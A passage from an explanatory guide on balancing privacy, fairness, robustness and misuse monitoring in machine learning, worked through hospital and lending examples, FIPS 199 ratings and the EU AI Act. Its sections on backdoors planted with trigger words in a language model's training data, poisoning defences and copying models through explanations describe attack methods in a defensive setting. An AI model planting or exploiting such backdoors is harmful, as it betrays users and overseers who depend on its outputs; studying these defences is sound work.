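4. Suppose h does not give everyone the same answer. Then it must treat some woman's scan differently from some man's. If it disagrees only about two women, any man's answer will differ from one of theirs. Say h answers "no tumour" for the woman and "tumour" for the man.
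5. Imagine a dataset made entirely of copies of these two scans, in which most of the women have tumours and most of the men do not. On this dataset, h misses every tumour in women and finds every tumour in men. It is unfair, which contradicts step 3. If the answers in step 4 are the other way round, the same argument works with the sexes swapped.
6. Therefore h must give everyone the same answer.

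If 3 per cent of patients have tumours, a model that always answers "no tumour" is 97 per cent accurate and completely useless.

Allowing a small gap between the groups, such as 5 percentage points, does not avoid this result, because the gap in step 5 is 100 points. Letting the process produce an unfair model on rare occasions does help. Cummings and colleagues proved that a useful private learner can be approximately fair with high probability.

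Suppose e^ε is 2 and the hospital accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of an unfair model. Changing one record can double the probability of a given model, so changing 30 can multiply it by about a billion. A model that is almost impossible on one dataset can therefore be the usual result on another that differs in 30 records. The process can adapt to its data, so step 3 no longer follows.

Adding δ to the privacy guarantee also breaks step 1 of the argument, because a probability no larger than δ may then drop to zero. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) points out that the pure form, without δ, is rarely used in practice. The argument also requires the process to handle absurd datasets, such as one in which identical scans have different diagnoses. Agarwal suggests that the result might change if the proof covered only realistic data.

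*Differentially Private Fair Learning* describes two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalised odds. Only one requires access to each person's group when the model is in use. Chang and Shokri note that these algorithms protect only the sensitive attribute, such as race, and not whether someone's record was in the data. They also report a significant drop in accuracy.

The theorem is a good reason not to promise that every model will be fair, but it is little help in estimating the size of the conflict in a real hospital, for which the experiments on small groups are a better guide.

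### Robustness can be uneven

A defence can make a model more robust on average while leaving some classes worse off. Suppose a model flags a scan if its largest shadow is wider than a cut-off, and an attacker can change the measured width by 1 mm. A hospital has 900 healthy scans with shadows spread evenly from 0 to 4 mm, 50 scans with small tumours from 4.5 to 6 mm, and 50 scans with large tumours from 10 to 14 mm.

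| | Cut-off at 4.25 mm | Cut-off at 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Small tumours missed without an attack | 0 | 17 |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged under attack | 169 | 0 |
| Small tumours missed under attack | 25 | 50 |
| Large tumours missed under attack | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors under attack | 194 | 50 |

Adversarial training would set the cut-off at 5 mm because the model then makes far fewer errors under attack. But it would also miss a third of the small tumours even without an attack, and all of them under attack.

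Part of this conflict is unavoidable. Some healthy scans and small tumours are so similar that an attacker can make either look like the other, so no model can get both right. The hospital can still choose which patients the errors affect. If it counted each missed tumour as seriously as 20 false alarms, the lower cut-off would be better.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found a large disparity of this kind on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 67 per cent of attacked car images but only 17 per cent of attacked cat images. Without an attack, the figures were 93 and 65 per cent. The classes had equal numbers of training images, so a shortage of cat images did not cause the disparity.

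*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found uneven results across balanced classes, and warned that an attacker could target a vulnerable class such as pedestrians. It found that ordinary models were uneven too and that adversarial training tended to widen the gap, whereas the first paper reported no similar problem with ordinary training. Both papers studied classes of objects, so they are only indirect evidence about groups of people.

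Researchers have since tried varying the strength of the practice attacks by class and training for the worst-performing class. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many such attempts, including several from 2025 and 2026, so the problem is probably unsolved. It also gives a way to measure the differences between classes without running attacks or retraining the model, which could help a team that has inherited a finished model.

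Filters that remove suspicious training data can also harm small groups. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans, including 200 from patients with metal implants, and removes the most unusual 1 per cent. If 60 of the 100 discarded scans show implants, the filter has removed 30 per cent of the implant scans but only 0.4 per cent of the others. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which adding more data made this worse, because the filter classified more minority records as outliers.

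Removing outliers can also reduce privacy. When engineers retrain the model without them, it memorises other records instead, and the people in those records become easier to detect. A doctor should therefore look at a sample of the records a filter rejects before the hospital deletes them.

The risk is similar for text. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model scores as out of place. It cut a backdoor's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about 8 per cent and lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. They did not check whose texts accounted for the lost accuracy. The filter could also delete dialect words, so a team should test it on the dialects its users write in.

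### Stopping misuse has costs for privacy and fairness

Monitoring for misuse requires access to messages that users may want to keep private. If staff open only accounts with several flags, they read far fewer innocent messages, but the software still has to scan every message and record which account sent it.

Differential privacy cannot remove this conflict, because it hides what any one person did, which is what a misuse monitor has to find out. Suppose a monitor flags the billing clerk's account 99 per cent of the time if he is writing scams and 0.1 per cent of the time if he is not. The ratio between these rates is 990, so ε must be at least ln 990, or about 6.9. With an ε of 0.69, the monitor could flag a guilty clerk at most twice as often as an innocent one, which would make it useless.

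A provider can protect privacy better when it only needs to know about general trends. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. Clio may reveal a new kind of scam that many accounts are attempting, but a summary designed to hide individuals is less likely to expose one clerk. The hospital would still need rules on who may open a flagged account and how long it keeps the messages.

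Misuse filters can also treat groups differently. Maarten Sap and co-authors found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English. A filter for scams or weapons could have a similar fault if its training data had few examples of some dialects.

Rules that act on repeated flags can magnify such a difference. Suppose the filter wrongly flags requests in a dialect twice as often as requests in standard English. If false alarms are independent, an innocent customer's chance of an account review under the earlier three-flag rule is roughly proportional to the cube of the false-alarm rate, so innocent dialect speakers would face reviews about eight times as often.

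The provider could use a more lenient threshold for the dialect, but a malicious user could then write requests in the dialect or have a model translate them into it. Training the filter on more examples of the dialect is better because it can reduce false alarms without making the filter easier to evade. This conflict comes mainly from the filter's quality and is not inherent in preventing misuse.

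Secrecy about a model can also prevent outsiders from discovering bias. The earlier test for equal miss rates in men and women needed 8,000 tumour scans. If the operator limited queries to 100 a day to make copying harder, an outside auditor would need 80 days to run the test.

Explanations of a model's answers can also help attackers. An explanation might show a patient the smallest change to a scan that would have reversed the diagnosis. Many such explanations could show that the model relies on something irrelevant, but they also show where its decision boundary lies. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which attackers used them to copy a model with fewer queries. Other studies in their survey found that explanations made evasion and membership inference easier.

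The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by giving a trusted auditor more access than the public. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than query access. The auditor could work on the hospital's computers under a confidentiality agreement. Patients would then have to trust the auditor, so the hospital should at least publish the results and let the auditor choose the tests.

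### When one objective helps another

Differential privacy can also make poisoning harder, since it limits how much a model learns from any one record. Waheed and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by adding a trigger word to some of the 67,349 training records. The table shows the share of test reviews on which the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer.

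| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The defence worked very well against 67 poisoned records but not at all against 3,367. It reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with ε at 8, and by up to 7.6 points with ε at 1. The weaker privacy setting, ε = 8, protected almost as well against the backdoor, so a team worried mainly about poisoning could reasonably choose it.

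The formal guarantee explains little of this success. Even with an ε of 1 for each record, five poisoned records have a combined ε of 5, which is too weak to guarantee much. The protection against 67 records must therefore come from the practical effects of clipping and noise, and an attacker who designed the poison with these in mind might do better.

Waheed and colleagues cite two studies with different findings. One found that privately trained models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and the other attributed the protection to clipping alone. A hospital should test its own model with different amounts of poisoned data before relying on private training as a defence.

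Fairness can sometimes help privacy too. In the earlier example, the model flagged 26 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, so someone who knew only that a patient was flagged could guess "man" and be right 63 per cent of the time. If the model satisfied demographic parity, that guess would be right only half the time. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof and experiments that support this effect, but they also cite an exception in which an attacker who knew the details of the fairness method could still infer the sensitive attribute.

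However, a hospital should not accept more missed tumours or false alarms just to hide patients' sex, which is usually in their records anyway. This protection matters more to a lender that has to keep an applicant's ethnicity private.

Collecting more scans from small groups is probably the most useful step. It gives the model more to learn from and makes each patient's record less influential. Chang and Shokri found that larger training sets reduced the privacy risk for the worst-off subgroup. The scans have to come from new patients, because repeated scans of the same few people would make those people easier to detect. The hospital also needs the new patients' consent and will have more records to protect.

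## How can conflicting objectives be ranked and written down?

A team that can't fully meet all its objectives has to decide how much of one to give up for another. It can rate how bad each failure would be, discard clearly inferior options, or set fixed limits on some objectives and do as well as it can on the rest. All three methods still require judgement, though lawmakers have sometimes already made part of the decision.

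### Rating the impact of a failure

US federal agencies rate their systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). An agency assesses separately how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.

| Rating | Effect on the organisation | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It does its main jobs noticeably less well | Minor |
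| Moderate | It does its main jobs significantly less well | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | It cannot do at least one of its main jobs | Death or life-threatening injury |

The agency first rates each type of information. The whole system then takes the highest rating for each property, a rule known as the high-water mark. The hospital's ratings might look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
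|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and results | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Staff rota | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Public teaching images | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

Integrity is rated high because a missed tumour can kill. The rating "not applicable" is allowed only for the confidentiality of a type of information. It would suit Husky AI's training images because they are public.

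The ratings are a starting point for choosing controls. According to Radack (2004) in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, the agency then adjusts the controls to local threats and costs and records its reasons, and an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The ratings are less useful for settling conflicts. The hospital's table suggests putting integrity ahead of confidentiality, which favours adversarial training even though it can expose training data. But the ratings only rank the properties, so they can't show whether a tiny gain in robustness justifies a large increase in leakage. They also give no order when two properties have the same rating. Some organisations use the highest of the three ratings for the whole system, as Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains. The hospital's system would then be rated "high", which hides the difference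 between integrity and confidentiality that could have helped settle the conflict.

Managers can also override the rule. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system gets a low rating for confidentiality, and the managers raise it to moderate because they think a leak about how the system works would do more harm than a low rating implies. Their reasoning is sensible, but other managers could have kept the low rating.

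NIST (2026) has started to apply FIPS 199 to AI. In its draft outline of security controls for predictive models, NIST assumes that every such system has a moderate impact, and asks for comments on this. Moderate is too low for a tumour model and probably too high for Husky AI. One of the outline's two use cases is a model that screens job applicants, where bias is an obvious danger, but the project focuses on confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title reflects an executive order that required NIST to switch from "AI" to "SI".

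FIPS 199 lets agencies add their own "security designators", so an agency could rate bias and misuse on the same scale. But the agency would still have no way to choose between two objectives with equal ratings.

### Removing inferior options

In this invented example, a lender wants a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Ninety per cent of its applicants belong to an ethnic majority and 10 per cent to a minority. The lender has trained three models and measured, for each, the share of training records that an attacker can identify at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

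| Model | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Records identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 90% | 86% | 89.6% | 4 points | 8% |
| B: private training | 88% | 79% | 87.1% | 9 points | 1.3% |
| C: private training, more minority data | 87% | 83% | 86.6% | 4 points | 1.3% |

The overall figure for C is 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 83 = 86.6. Random guessing would identify 1 per cent of the records, so B and C leak very little.

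Vassilev and colleagues suggest comparing such options by Pareto optimality. An option is Pareto inefficient if another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The other options form the Pareto front. Suppose the lender has also trained model D, which is 86 per cent accurate for the majority and 78 per cent for the minority, and leaks 1.5 per cent. C is more accurate for both groups, has a smaller gap between them and leaks less, so the lender can discard D without deciding what it values most.

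It can't discard any of the others this way, because A is the most accurate but leaks the most, and B is slightly more accurate overall than C but has a much larger gap. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually "no mathematically best trade-off" and that organisations may have to decide which properties to prioritise.

A useless option can also be on the front. A model that approves everyone learns nothing from the training records, so an attacker can do no better than guess. It would be on the front because none of the lender's other models leaks as little. Adding more measures makes it harder to rule out any option. If the lender added the cost of training to the table, D might return to the front because it was the cheapest to train.

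The front also depends on which options the team has tried. Before anyone trained C, the lender seemed to have to choose between privacy and fairness. Collecting more minority data let it train C, which has A's small gap and B's low leakage, with some loss of accuracy. A team that dislikes every option on the front should look for new ones before it argues about priorities.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing a new defence on all the relevant properties at once, which takes more resources than testing them separately. This is justified here because a team that tested B only for leakage would have considered it a success.

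### Setting fixed limits

The lender can also treat some objectives as limits and do as well as possible on what remains:

maximise overall accuracy, subject to

- accuracy gap ≤ 5 points
- training records identified at 1% false alarms ≤ 2%

A fails on confidentiality and B fails on bias. C passes both tests, so the lender chooses it, although it is the least accurate of the three.

This method makes it easy to calculate how much accuracy the lender gives up for each limit. Without the limit on leakage, it would choose A and gain 3 points of accuracy. Without the limit on bias, it would choose B and gain only 0.5 points. The lender should know both figures before it commits to the limits, because limiting leakage lowers accuracy six times as much as limiting bias does.

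Fixed limits may rule out every model, as they would have if the lender had trained only A and B. The lender should decide beforehand whether it would then keep searching, loosen a limit or continue without a model. Limits also create an abrupt cut-off. A model that leaked 2.1 per cent would fail even if it were much more accurate than C, while a gap of 4.9 points would be treated the same as no gap.

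A model can meet a limit on average leakage and still harm a small group. Suppose 10 per cent of B's training records come from the minority, and the attacker identifies 4 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the majority's. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per cent, which is well within the limit, but all the leakage above the level of guessing affects the minority. The limit should therefore apply to each group separately. C meets this stricter limit if it leaks 1.3 per cent in both groups.

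The limit on the gap needs a minimum standard alongside it, just as the hospital's limit on differences in miss rates does. C has the same gap as A only because accuracy fell by 3 points in both groups.

Finally, the lender's test, like the hospital's, must be large enough. With 1,000 test applicants from each group, C's true gap could be as high as 7.1 points, but with 10,000 from each, it is probably below 5.

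### What has the law already settled?

To measure the accuracy gap, the lender has to know which applicants belong to the minority. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which it treats as a special category of personal data. Preventing bias can therefore conflict with protecting personal data even before the lender trains a model.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally dealt with this conflict. It let providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them, use such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The use must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

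- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
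- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The main change is who may use the permission. The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, as the law firm Orrick points out in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 4a also covers deployers (the organisations that use these systems) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A lender that buys its model from another company can now test it for ethnic bias under the same conditions. The regulation's preamble gives a good reason for the change, which is that deployers can cause bias too. But Article 4a does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

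The strict standard was disputed during the negotiations. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the later political agreement reinstated that standard.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, as proposed, so they will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Companies can already use the permission in Article 4a to prepare for them.

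Some of the conditions could make bias harder to monitor. The ban on access by other parties may prevent the lender from giving the ethnicity records to an outside auditor, who would then have to design the test and let the lender's staff run it. If the lender corrects the bias in one model, deletes the records as the deletion rule requires, and retrains a year later, it may have to collect ethnicity data again to check the new model.

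Article 4a determines whether the lender may collect the data, but not how to choose between A, B and C. It sets no maximum for the gap or the leakage.

Lawmakers sometimes set a firmer limit, as the same regulation does for one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Companies can't justify breaking this rule by citing their system's accuracy or popularity. They still have to judge which safeguards are adequate, and any monitoring for misuse must comply with privacy law. Preventing this misuse is therefore mandatory, but it still conflicts with protecting users' messages.

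### Writing the objectives down

The lender's written objectives could fit in one table. The owners and the figure of 85 per cent are invented too.

| Objective | Asset | Measure | Limit | Owner | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep past applicants' records confidential | Training records | Share identified at 1% false alarms, in each group | At most 2% | Head of security | Retraining, or a stronger published attack |
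| Prevent a biased model | Lending model | Difference in accuracy between the groups | At most 5 points | Head of compliance | Retraining, or a change in who applies |
| Protect the data used to test for bias | Ethnicity records | People with access who are not on the approved list | None | Head of security | A new bias test, or a change of staff |
| Make accurate decisions | Loan decisions | Overall accuracy | As high as the other limits allow, and at least 85% | Head of lending | Retraining, or a rise in unpaid loans |

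Each column prevents a common kind of vagueness. Without a named asset, staff might protect the database and forget the model trained on it. Two people with the same test results can disagree about whether the lender has met an objective that has no measure.

Accuracy and bias have different owners so that nobody can quietly trade one for the other. This works only if each owner can stop a release and a more senior person settles disputes. The earlier interviews showed that departments often try to pass such responsibilities to each other, so the lender should get each owner's agreement before filling in the column.

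The triggers are there because a limit can become outdated. If a new attack identifies 3 per cent of C's training records, C now fails even though it hasn't changed. The preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends reconsidering the tolerance for AI risks often, since both attacks and defences keep changing. An annual review is a useful fallback, but a lender that relied on it alone might use a failing model for months.

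The lender should also record which options it rejected and why. One sentence would do: "We chose C over A because A identified 8 per cent of past applicants, and we accepted a loss of 3 points in overall accuracy." A future manager who wants to loosen the limit would then know what it was for. Outsiders may also need to see the reasoning, because the amended AI Act lets national bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act.

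### Who should set the limits, and who pays?

The draft by Megas and colleagues describes setting priorities as a subjective exercise, and includes agreement among stakeholders as one of its goals. That is sensible, but the people with most at stake may not be in the room. For every 10,000 new applicants, the lender's models would make these numbers of wrong decisions:

| Model | Majority (9,000 people) | Minority (1,000 people) | Total |
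|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 140 | 1,040 |
| B | 1,080 | 210 | 1,290 |
| C | 1,170 | 170 | 1,340 |

Choosing C over A means 300 more wrong decisions about new applicants, 270 of them about people in the majority. It also gives more privacy to past applicants, whose records are in the training set. If that set has 100,000 records, the attacker can identify 8,000 of them from A but only 1,300 from C.

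Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what an attacker would learn. If the training data covers everyone who ever applied, an attacker who identifies a record learns only that the person once wanted a loan. The lender could then reasonably decide that 2 per cent is too strict and choose A. If the data covers only people who failed to repay, the attacker learns that the person failed to repay, and the strict limit is much easier to defend.

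The choice between B and C is easier to justify. C makes 90 more mistakes in the majority and 40 fewer in the minority, for a total of 50 more. A lender that looked only at the total would choose B, which gives the wrong decision to 21 per cent of minority applicants and 12 per cent of majority applicants.

The totals also combine two different mistakes. A wrong refusal denies someone a loan, while a wrong approval loses the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. A lender setting the limits alone has a reason to worry more about wrong approvals. Whoever sets the limits should therefore see separate figures for each kind of mistake in each group.

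The lender's executives should probably make the final decision, because they are legally responsible for it and can pay for the controls. But they should consult people who represent applicants, including the minority, before they set the numbers. Few applicants could say whether 2 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is acceptable, but they can discuss how many people would lose a loan and how many might have their records exposed. Specialists can then turn their answer into a limit.

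When the executives choose the limits also matters. If they choose after seeing the final results, someone who prefers A can propose a leakage limit of 10 per cent. If they choose before anyone has trained a model, they may set limits that are impossible or far too easy to meet. A reasonable compromise is to train some trial models, agree on the limits, and then test the final candidates on data that nobody has used before.

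The lender could also pay staff to check the applications for which C's predictions are least certain. If they corrected 300 of C's 1,340 mistakes without adding new ones, overall accuracy would return to A's 89.6 per cent. New applicants would then get as many correct decisions as under A, and the lender would spend more on salaries to protect past applicants' privacy.
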